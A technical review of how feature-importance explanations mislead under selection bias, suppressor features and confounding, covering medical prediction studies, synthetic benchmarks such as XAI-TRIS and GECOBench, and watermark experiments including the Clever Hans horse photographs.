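*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) finds the same problem in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). Doctors check for a blocked heart artery that needs treatment by threading a thin tube to the heart, a procedure called catheterization. They choose patients for it partly by their ECG and partly by symptoms and blood tests, which an ECG model doesn't see. A patient whose ECG looks normal but who is catheterized anyway probably had some other strong sign of disease. Among catheterized patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore indicate a higher risk, just as the absence of the trait did in the clinic's records.

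Schubert and colleagues trained three models on catheterized patients from a US hospital to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. On catheterized patients, the models had an AUC between 0.74 and 0.77. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They also tested the models on patients who got neither catheterization nor a stress test, with a major cardiac event within 30 days as the outcome. The AUC fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, so the models tended to give higher scores to the patients who were less likely to have such an event.

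The change of outcome could explain some of that drop. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing several models on the same untested patients and the same outcome. Schubert and colleagues trained each model to predict a different diagnosis, using catheterized patients from a hospital in Chongqing. The models for types of heart attack, which are more often visible on an ECG, scored between 0.68 and 0.71. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.31. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest scores from this model, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest. Even an importance score that described this model perfectly could make signs of a healthy heart look like signs of danger.

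Their simulation suggests that better modelling would not have prevented this. They calculated the exact risk among tested patients, so there was no estimation error, and the ranking of untested patients still reversed. This happened only when the ECG could not detect many cases and doctors relied heavily on other information to decide whom to test.

Developers can also create selection bias themselves by dropping records with missing values. *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (Delord, 2026) discusses an equation for predicting kidney failure that needs a urine test, which only about 30% of the relevant patients in the UK get each year. Doctors order the urine test when a blood test shows declining kidney function or when a patient seems at high risk for other reasons. Among patients with complete records, those whose kidney function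 looks good are therefore more likely to have had some other worrying sign. Delord argues that this can distort every predictor's association with kidney failure, but does not estimate by how much.

### Remedies and their assumptions

An analyst who knew the four selection probabilities could recover the true odds ratio by dividing the observed one by the factor in the formula. Usually the best they can do is try a range of plausible values and see whether selection could explain the whole association. Griffith and colleagues also recommend testing a feature known to have no effect on the outcome. If it is associated with the outcome in the data, selection may be responsible, though a hidden confounder could produce the same result.

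Another remedy is inverse probability weighting, which weights each record by one divided by its probability of entering the data. If the clinic recorded 10% of the 810 people with neither the trait nor the disease, each of those 81 records would count ten times, and the association would disappear. The method assumes that every kind of person had some chance of entering the data, so it cannot correct the original records, which contain nobody from that group.

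Weighting also assumes that the analyst has the right selection probabilities. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the ECG did not prevent the reversal. Weights based on the true selection probabilities did, but those depended on information that the model lacked. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports a partial correction in a different setting, tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Using only the problems that the model solved correctly biases these tests, and weights based on the number of reasoning steps removed just 23% to 34% of that bias.

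Analysts sometimes take the probabilities from other sources. Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024), in *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, studied COVID-19 patients in a London hospital trust. In the first wave, Black patients appeared to have a 42% lower risk of death than white patients, although studies of the wider population had found no such advantage. Learoyd and colleagues used national data to estimate the probability of hospital admission for each ethnic group, separately for people who survived and people who died. After weighting, the estimate changed to a 6% higher risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% lower to twice as high. One reason the interval is so wide is that the weights were very unequal, with a white patient who survived counting about 800 times and one who died counting about once.

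They assumed that 90% of the people who died had been in hospital, regardless of ethnicity. London data suggested the figure was between 72% and 82%. Lowering it for everyone made little difference, but lowering it only for ethnic minorities raised their estimated risk considerably. No data were available to show whether the figure differed by ethnicity.

Developers who know only some of the causes of selection may still be able to estimate how badly a model could perform elsewhere. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate an upper limit on the model's average error in the wider population. They simulated selection in a US health dataset of 255,612 people. Their limit was at least as high as the true error in 97% of the tests, compared with 82% for the estimate from the best standard weighting method. The method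 requires that, among people who are alike on all the causes of selection, entry into the dataset does not depend on the outcome. The clinic's records violate this, because having the disease is itself enough to get someone recorded. The method also does not correct the model's importance scores.

A second sample, selected differently, can reveal a bias in the first. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (Ueland, Basnet and colleagues, 2026) studied tears in the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder joint. When the comparison group was limited to people whose shoulder scans showed no tear, type 1 diabetes appeared to protect against tears, with an odds ratio of 0.75. Without that requirement, the odds ratio was 1.78. About 4% of the scanned comparison group had type 1 diabetes, compared with 1% of the unscanned group, which is close to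 the national rate. Doctors scan shoulders that hurt, and diabetes may contribute to other painful shoulder conditions, which could explain the higher rate in the scanned group.

The second group may also be biased. Its members averaged 11 days of recorded hospital use, while the patients with tears had at least 28, so the hospital had fewer chances to record diabetes in the second group. A random sample of the population would avoid both problems, and Griffith and colleagues consider better sampling at the design stage the best solution. But people can refuse to take part, and if their reasons are related to both the feature and the outcome, the new sample will be biased too.

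## Why scores cannot separate causes, confounded features and suppressors

The same model can be the best possible predictor under three different causal structures. An example is the linear model $f = x_1 - x_2$, which predicts the yield $y$ of a field. Every variable is a deviation from its average, to keep the numbers simple.

In world A, a satellite estimates the yield, but haze $d$ distorts its reading. A ground station measures the haze:

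$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The haze has nothing to do with the yield, so $x_2$ is a suppressor.

In world B, $x_1$ is rainfall and $x_2$ is the number of pests. The two are independent, rain raises the yield, and pests lower it:

$$y = x_1 - x_2$$

World C has the same two features, but here the pests do no damage. Good soil keeps them away and also raises the yield. Nobody has recorded the soil quality $u$, which is independent of rainfall:

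$$x_2 = -u, \qquad y = x_1 + u$$

The number of pests is now a confounded feature. In all three worlds $x_1 - x_2$ equals $y$ exactly, so the model never makes an error. If $x_2$ also has a variance of 1 in each world, the usual scores for it come out the same:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of $x_2$ | Suppressor | Cause | Confounded feature |
| Gradient | −1 | −1 | −1 |
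| Marginal Shapley value when $x_2 = 2$ | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Increase in squared error after shuffling $x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of $x_2$ and $y$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Change in $y$ if somebody raises $x_2$ by 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The gradient and the marginal Shapley value follow from the weight of −1. Shuffling gives each field the $x_2$ of another field, so the output is wrong by the difference between two independent draws of $x_2$. The mean square of this difference is twice the variance of $x_2$.

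A farmer who reads the score of −2 as a reason to spray would get a better harvest only in world B. In world C, spraying would kill the pests but not change the yield. In world A, clearing the haze would improve the satellite image but not the yield. The score of $x_1$ is just as ambiguous, because the gradient is 1 in every world, although $x_1$ is an effect of the yield in world A and a cause of it in worlds B and C.

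### What data can settle

Anyone who has the records as well as the model can recognise world A from a plain correlation between $x_2$ and $y$. The number of pests in worlds B and C is associated with the yield, but the haze in world A is not.

Conditional Shapley values also respond to the difference. In worlds B and C the features are independent, so the conditional scores equal the marginal ones. In world A, suppose that $y$ and $d$ are normally distributed with variance 1, and that a field has $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, so its yield is 1. Knowing only $x_2$ tells us nothing about the output, while knowing only $x_1$ leads us to expect 1.5, since half the variance of $x_1$ is haze. Learning $x_2$ therefore adds 0 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second. Its score is the average, −0.25, instead of −2. This is still not zero, and someone who sees only that number cannot tell that it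 belongs to a suppressor.

In both world B and world C, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and $y$ equals $x_1 - x_2$. If rainfall and pests have the same distributions in the two worlds, every possible record is as likely in one world as in the other. No calculation on the model and these records can therefore tell the two worlds apart, however many fields are recorded. This remains true if the same random noise is added to the yield in both worlds.

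An experiment would separate them. *Null importance* proves that a randomly assigned feature is associated with the outcome exactly when it affects the outcome. The proof assumes that every value of interest has some chance of being assigned, and that a value has the same effect whether somebody sets it or it arises on its own. If an agronomist released different numbers of pests on randomly chosen fields, yield would fall as the number of pests rose in world B. In world C the association would disappear, because the agronomist, not the soil, would determine where the pests are.

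Knowledge from outside the data can replace the experiment. For example, an entomologist may know that this species doesn't eat the crop. Haufe and colleagues similarly argue that weights which cancel noise in one dataset would mean something completely different in another, where the features are independent and the model adds up separate information about the target. They also cite a result by Karimi and colleagues that recommending actions to people generally requires full knowledge of the causal model behind the data, which observation alone cannot supply.

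### The suppressor's score, method by method

World A is an extreme case because the second feature measures the disturbance perfectly. The example with two noisy features from the section on colliders is more realistic. In that example, $x_1 = y + h_1$ and $x_2 = h_2$, where the noise terms $h_1$ and $h_2$ have variances $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear model has weights $w_1 = 0.70$ and $w_2 = -0.71$. Wilming and colleagues worked out what a range of methods return for this model. The table gives the values for a case with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, where the output is about 0.69. Permutation importance, pixel flipping, the pattern and FIRM are global scores, so they are the same for every case.

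| Method | Informative feature $x_1$ | Suppressor $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME, slope of the partial dependence curve | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Marginal Shapley values, integrated gradients, LRP | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Nearest counterfactual (change in the feature) | −0.49 | +0.49 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
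| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |
| Marginal plot (height at this case) | 0.95 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.68 | 0 |

Most of the non-zero scores follow directly from the weight. The partial dependence curve of $x_2$ is the average of $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ over all values of $x_1$, which is the falling line $-0.71\,x_2$. LIME fits a linear model to a linear function, so its coefficients are approximately proportional to that function's weights. LRP divides the output in proportion to the contributions $w_1 x_1$ and $w_2 x_2$, which gives 1.41 and −0.71.

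For integrated gradients, the average gradient of a linear model is simply its weight, so the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_2 = (x_2 - x'_2)\,w_2$$

With a baseline of zero this is −0.71. Wilming and colleagues print a different formula, which is half the weight times the difference between the squares of $x_2$ and its baseline. That formula cannot be right, because the scores have to add up to the change in output, and here they would add up to 1.05 when the output has changed by only 0.69. The conclusion that the suppressor gets a non-zero score is still correct, except when $x_2$ equals its baseline.

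A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change to the input that would change the decision. The decision changes where the output crosses zero, which for this model is a straight line in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The shortest way to a line is perpendicular to it, and that is the direction of the weights. Since the squares of the weights add up to 1, the nearest point on the line is

$$x^* = x - f(x)\,w$$

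For our case this is (1.51, 1.49), so following the explanation would mean raising the suppressor and lowering the informative feature by the same amount. Here too the printed formula gives a different point that is not on the line, but reaching it still requires changing the suppressor.

The conditional Shapley value averages over two orderings. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds nothing, because it says nothing about the output by itself. If it comes second, it adds the weight times the difference between its actual value and the value that $x_1$ led us to expect:

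$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_2\,\bigl(x_2 - E[x_2 \mid x_1]\bigr)$$

When $x_1 = 2$, the noise is probably high, and the average $x_2$ among such cases is 0.64. The score is half the product of −0.71 and 0.36, or −0.13.

Permutation importance and pixel flipping both measure damage to the predictions. Pixel flipping deletes features, for example by blanking out pixels, while permutation importance shuffles their values. The term $w_2 x_2$ normally removes noise with a variance of $w_2^2 s_2^2$, about 0.25, from the output. Deleting $x_2$ leaves that noise in and raises the squared error by the same amount. Shuffling $x_2$ leaves the noise in and adds unrelated noise of the same size, so the error rises by 0.51, from 0.23 to 0.74. Both increases are larger for $x_1$ because the model loses the signal too.

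The methods that return zero relate each feature to the output separately. A marginal plot shows the average output among cases with a given value of $x_2$. In those cases $x_1$ averages $1.01\,x_2$, so the average output is $0.70 \times 1.01\,x_2 - 0.71\,x_2$, which is zero up to rounding, and the curve is flat. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure of Zien and colleagues, is the standard deviation of that curve, so it is also zero. The pattern is the covariance of each feature with the output, and its value for $x_2$ is zero for the same reason.

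All three need the data as well as the model, but using the data is not enough to rule out a suppressor. Conditional Shapley values also use the data, yet they give the suppressor a score because one of the two orderings adds $x_2$ when $x_1$, a collider, is already held fixed. In the three worlds of the yield model, the pattern of $x_2$ is 0 for the haze and −1 for both harmful and harmless pests, so it excludes the haze but does not separate the two kinds of pest.

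Looking only at the highest scores does not solve the problem. Permutation importance ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ here, but the gradient does not. With more features, permutation importance can fail too. In the earlier example with three sensors, suppose the brain signal and the heartbeat each have variance 1. Shuffling the sensor that records only the heartbeat then raises the squared error by 2, while shuffling either of the two informative sensors raises it by only 1.

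### The statistical association property

Wilming and colleagues turned the complaint about suppressors into a formal requirement, the statistical association property (SAP). A method has the property if a non-zero score $e_j$ for feature $j$ always implies that the feature and the target are statistically dependent:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Scores estimated from data are almost never exactly zero, so in practice "non-zero" means significantly different from zero. A method with this property may still give an associated feature a score of zero, for instance because the model ignores it. Even a useless method that scored every feature zero would have the property, and Haufe and colleagues present the property as necessary but not sufficient.

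Haufe and colleagues list eleven methods and variants that lack the SAP, including every method with a non-zero score for $x_2$ in the table above. They also point out that developers cannot use such methods to identify confounded features, because confounded features are associated with the target and these methods cannot tell associated features from suppressors. According to *Feature salience*, a watermark that acts only as a suppressor could get a high score even though the model would not be using it as a shortcut.

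The two-feature example is enough to refute a guarantee, but it does not show how common strong suppressors are in real data. The SAP is also not a causal criterion. It rules out a score for the haze in world A but allows one for the pests in both of the other worlds. It also applies to features one at a time, which Martin and Haufe consider insufficient because some information exists only in combinations of features.

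### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers usually do not know which features should score highly, so they often test explanations against the model instead. They call an explanation "faithful" if removing the features it ranks highly makes the model's predictions worse. Pixel flipping is the best-known test of this kind.

Such a test favours explanations that give a suppressor a high score. In the example with two noisy features, deleting $x_2$ lowers the accuracy from 97% to 87%, so an explanation that gives it a score of zero appears to have missed something. In the example with three sensors, deleting the one that records only the heartbeat raises the squared error by 1, while deleting an informative sensor raises it by 0.5. If the scores are supposed to match these increases in error, the suppressor should get twice the score of an informative sensor.

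Deletion tests can give different results for the same pair of explanations depending on how many sensors they delete. Once both informative sensors are gone, the third, the suppressor, contributes only noise and the error reaches 2, which is worse than having no sensors at all. Over the whole sequence of deletions, a ranking that puts the suppressor last therefore raises the error more, and so looks more faithful, than one that puts it first.

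Some researchers retrain the model after each deletion so that it can adapt to the missing feature, as in *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR). In the example with two noisy features, retraining without $x_2$ recovers none of the lost accuracy. *Null importance* explains why. Given a flexible enough type of model and a suitable measure of error, removing a feature leaves the lowest achievable error unchanged exactly when that feature is independent of the target *given all the others*. A suppressor is independent of the target by itself, but not given the others.

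Wilming and colleagues conclude that these tests are themselves importance scores. If so, checking an attribution with pixel flipping only shows whether two scores agree. This objection is fair if the purpose is to learn about the target, but not if a developer only wants to drop unused inputs. Even then, the tests tell the developer nothing about causes. In the yield model, replacing $x_2$ with its average raises the squared error by 1 in all three worlds.

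*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that faithfulness tests are still common and examines whether better results on them mean that people understand a model better. The study showed 200 participants explanations that resembled attributions and were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct by a known standard, then asked them to predict how artificial time series would be classified. Fewer people predicted accurately with less correct explanations, though not every difference in correctness affected their predictions. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did well above chance.

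### Benchmarks with known answers

A researcher who generates the data knows which features are associated with the target, and can measure how much importance a method gives to the others. Wilming, Budding and their co-authors built the first benchmark for suppressors this way in *Scrutinizing XAI* (2022). Each image is 8 × 8 pixels and combines a signal, a disturbance and correlated random noise. The signal depends on the class and appears as one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The disturbance is unrelated to the class and appears in the upper left and upper right. The noise covers the whole image. Pixels in the upper right are therefore not associated with the class, but they help a model remove the disturbance from the upper left.

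They generated 100 sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost always right at the highest strength. They graded each method by its AUC, which here measures how well the absolute values of the scores rank informative pixels above uninformative ones.

- LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6.
- SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The SHAP variant was one that takes correlations between features into account.
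- The pattern and FIRM came close to 1 at the highest signal strength, and so did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two versions of the pattern for neural networks.

Permutation importance and LRP even gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contains no signal, than to the lower left corner, which contains no disturbance. The pattern's success is not very surprising, because the benchmark defines the right answer as association with the class, all the relationships in the data are linear, and the pattern measures linear association.

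*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the approach to non-linear problems. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain shapes made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces. In the first three tasks, the model has to tell a T from an L. The shapes are added to the background at fixed positions in the first task and multiply the background in the second. In the third, they appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In the fourth task, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Each task has three versions, with different backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel next to a shape contains information about the noise underneath the shape and can act as a suppressor.

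Clark and colleagues trained linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks on datasets of 40,000 images each, and kept only the types of model that classified at least 80% of test images correctly. They compared 16 explanation methods with four baselines that ignore the model, including edge-detection filters. One measure was the share of total importance that falls on the shapes.

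The methods usually did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, an edge filter called the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them in both the moving-shapes task and the matching-brightness task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but not on most of the others. Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different explanations, so a developer who switched networks might see different pixels marked "important" even if accuracy stayed the same.

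Clark and colleagues attribute the drop on smoothed noise to suppressors. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suppressors. To keep accuracy above 80%, they chose the strength of the shapes separately for each background. In the task with moving shapes, they used 0.575 for independent noise and 0.375 for smoothed noise, so the shapes were also fainter in the smoothed noise. Only the task with matching brightness used the same strength for both.

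If correlated features cause the problem, removing the correlations before training might solve it. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tests this with five transformations on a smaller version of the same images. Three of them raised the average results on smoothed noise almost to the level for independent noise, though the improvement varied between explanation methods. But in the theoretical example with two noisy features, four of the five transformations leave the suppressor with a non-zero weight.

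The exception is partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part of it that the others cannot predict. But the new $x_1$ is $x_1 - 1.01\,x_2$, the same combination the best model used before. The suppressor gets a weight of zero because the preprocessing has already subtracted it from $x_1$, and its information now counts towards that feature. This no longer works in general with more than two features, and partial regression was among the least effective transformations on the images.

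### Text and brain images

Later benchmarks used larger pretrained networks. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". A model has to recognise which version it is given. Only the altered words are associated with the answer, because the other words are the same in all three versions, apart from small grammatical adjustments.

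They trained several variants of BERT, a language model from 2018, and measured the share of importance that each explanation method assigned to the altered words. When they altered only the words for the subject of the sentence, this share stayed below 25% for most methods, although the retrained models classified 90% to 99% of the sentences correctly. Integrated gradients did best for BERT, but no method did as well as a simple baseline computed without the model, from the covariance between each word and the label.

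The methods may still have described BERT correctly. BERT was pretrained on large amounts of text in which some occupations and activities go with one gender, so it may have responded to words that were useless for this task. When Wilming and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on only their balanced sentences, almost every method placed importance much better. At least part of the misplaced importance therefore seems to come from BERT's pretraining. A benchmark based on the SAP counts importance on these words as an error whether or not the model used them.

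In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), Oliveira, Clark and colleagues used brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults. They added three to five artificial lesions to each image, either all round or all irregular, and trained an image network called VGG-16 to classify the lesions' shape. Because the lesions are blended into the scan by multiplication, the surrounding tissue can help the network separate a lesion from what lies beneath it. The surrounding tissue is therefore a possible suppressor.

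For an image whose lesions cover $n$ pixels, they checked how many of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels lay inside the lesions. Across the 2,371 images that all the networks classified correctly, individual explanations ranged from very good to very poor. Among networks with similar accuracy, those that were first trained to tell male from female brain scans had better explanations than those first trained on everyday photographs.

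Part of the spread may come from the measure. All the lesions in an image are of the same type, so a network could classify the image correctly from a single lesion. An explanation that faithfully highlighted only that lesion would score poorly, as would one that highlighted healthy tissue.

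## Watermark experiments

The benchmarks described so far measure how much importance explanation methods assign to the informative features. In watermark experiments, researchers choose which training images get the watermark, so they can also test whether the scores change when the same feature stops being informative. They can add a watermark to an image, or erase it, and see how the model's output changes, which requires no explanation method.

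### The horse photographs

The best-known case was discovered by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that computes statistics from small patches of an image and feeds them to a linear classifier. They were about equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

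On a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider. The other model's map was strongest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then looked through the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The benchmark's creators had not noticed them, and accuracy tests could not expose the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

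When they then erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse.

These edits are stronger evidence than the map. An LRP score is a share of the model's output, and its size depends on the rule LRP uses to divide that output. Editing the image and rerunning the model measures the tag's effect on the output directly. Erasing a tag leaves a retouched patch that the model might be reacting to, but adding the tag to the sports car image was enough to produce the wrong answer.

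To call the tag a shortcut, Lapuschkin and colleagues also needed to know that it was common on horse photographs and that horses elsewhere don't have copyright tags. The map showed them where to look, which is useful in a collection too large to check by hand. But the published edits cover only a few images, so they don't show how often the tag determined the model's answer.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioner's face and could not answer when he couldn't see it. Hiding the face from him was also an intervention on the input.

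Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar maps. It sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles or other show-jumping equipment. The program also revealed a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting the maps themselves. They had made the photographs square by repeating the border pixels to pad the edges. On aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

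*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) returned to the horse photographs with a method that compares explanations across many plausible versions of a network. The explanations consistently highlighted the watermark, so the result was probably not a quirk of one trained network. But the explanations would also agree if the method favoured bright lettering whether or not a network relied on it.

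### Three roles for a watermark

The tag on the horse photographs was a confounded feature. The likely confounder was the photographer, who took pictures at horse shows and added the tag to them. A model that relies on the tag will do worse on other photographers' pictures.

Suppose instead that a photographer stamps a watermark on a random half of all pictures. The watermark is then unrelated to the subject, but it changes the pixels it covers, and a model may learn to correct for that. In an invented example, a certain spot has a brightness of 0.6 in pictures of cats and 0.4 in pictures of dogs, and the watermark adds 0.2. A brightness of 0.6 could then come from a cat picture without the watermark or a dog picture with it. A model can distinguish the two cases by using a nearby pixel that is white only when the watermark is present. This pixel is called a suppressor because it helps the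 model identify the animal even though it is white equally often for cats and dogs.

A watermark can also be absent from all the training images. The model has then learned nothing about it, but the watermark can still change the output because the model processes its edges and brightness with the same calculations it uses for ears and fur.

Each case calls for a different response. A developer would want to stop the model from relying on a confounded watermark, but removing a suppressor would only make the model worse. If the watermark is new, the developer could keep watermarked pictures away from the model or add some to the training data. The watermark could get a high score in any of these three cases. It could also get one because it is salient, standing out through brightness or sharp edges, regardless of what the model has learned.

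### Earlier tests with planted artefacts

Planting a watermark in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, because the model might recognise the object instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ruled this out by assigning labels at random to photographs of two bird species, so that the birds themselves gave no information about the label. They altered every image that had been given one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting the colours. A model could then do better than chance only by using the alteration.

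They trained 100 models this way, and 70 of them classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. Nearly all the importance should then have fallen on the altered area, but none of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. The altered area covered 40% of the image on average and received 69% of SHAP's total importance. For watermarks, SHAP's share rose with the size of the lettering, although small lettering predicts the label just as well. The methods were also better at showing that a model had responded to a watermark than that it had responded to the absence of one.

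Zhou and colleagues did a similar experiment with beer reviews. They again assigned the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The model got over 97% of the reviews right. Some researchers read attention weights as importance scores, but these words received 8.6% of the model's total attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

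In these experiments the successful models all relied on the artefact, so the results cannot show how often a method raises a false alarm. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also tested for false alarms in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. To identify models that relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched. They classed a model as dependent if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

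They then gave both kinds of model images with the tag, and compared each explanation with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity measure equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for dog photographs:

| Method | Models that depend on the tag | Normal models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
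| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On this measure, the maps scored almost the same whether or not the model used the tag. The difference was larger for hand X-rays, where the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for dependent models and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones. None of the methods reliably revealed a dependence on background blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on an artefact, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, even among people who had been told to expect artefacts. The only group that clearly rejected these models, with a median of 2, knew about the artefacts and used TCAV, which tests whether a model responds to a concept the user names in advance.

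### Cats, dogs and a logo

In a 2026 experiment, Benedict Clark and colleagues directly compared all the roles of a watermark. Clark summarised the experiment in a talk on *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025). They used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and some text. They made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the third version, none did.

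They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, on each version. Then they calculated importance scores for the same test photographs twice, once with the watermark on all of them and once with it on none. The possible explanations for high scores predict different results for the stamped photographs:

| High scores go to | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
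|---|---|---|---|
| Informative features | High | Average | Average |
| Suppressors | High | High | Average |
| Features that are new to the model | Average | Average | High |
| Salient features | High | High | High |

(The confounded version gets a "high" in the second row because a watermark that is informative also covers part of the picture, so the model can still benefit from correcting for it.)

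When the position of the watermark varied, networks trained on confounded data had an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same confounding, but 0.79 on balanced test images, where the watermark no longer helped. Networks trained on balanced data scored 0.88 or 0.89 on all three kinds of test data, so they classified the animals equally well with and without watermarks.

The researchers measured the watermark's importance by dividing the average absolute score of its pixels by the average absolute score of all pixels in the image. A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels are as important as the average pixel, and 2 means twice as important. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so at a value of 2 it receives about 24% of the total importance.

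The table gives the averages for stamped photographs with the watermark in a fixed position. Gradient SHAP is similar to integrated gradients but uses random points between the baseline and the image. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are versions of LRP, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Deconvolution sends the output back through the network and keeps only the positive signals at each step. The last two rows do not use the model.

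| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Brightness of the image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On photographs without the watermark, the same pixels scored between 1.0 and 1.2 with every explanation method and type of training. So the scores rose when the watermark was present, whether it had been informative, useless or absent during training. This pattern is expected if the methods respond to salience. It also fits the earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that many explanation methods do no better than edge filters at locating informative pixels.

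Across all three types of training, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained at most 3%. Moving the watermark gave similar results.

The comparison between confounded and balanced training matters most when checking a model for shortcuts. An integrated gradients value of 1.8 might make a user suspect a shortcut, but a network that had learned to ignore the watermark's link with the animal would typically give 1.7.

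### Why some scores follow brightness

Part of the explanation is in the formulas. With a black image as the baseline, where every pixel is zero, the integrated gradients score is simply

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j \times \bar g_j$$

where $x_j$ is the pixel's brightness and $\bar g_j$ is the average gradient on the way from black to the actual image. With the same average gradient, a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets nine times the score of a pixel of brightness 0.1. A completely black pixel always gets zero, even if the model recognises black cats by their black fur.

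Gradient SHAP also multiplies gradients by the distance from the baseline, which was black in this experiment. In networks of this kind, LRP-ε scores are usually close to the gradient times the input. A pale watermark raises the pixel values, so all three methods tend to give it higher scores.

Clark and colleagues checked this by reversing the colour code, so that 0 meant the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The recoded photographs contain the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But a pixel value of 0.9 becomes 0.1. If the pixel's average gradient was 2, its score was 1.8. An equivalent model for the recoded images has a gradient of −2, so the score is now −0.2. Its absolute value has fallen by a factor of nine, although the picture and the model's behaviour are the same.

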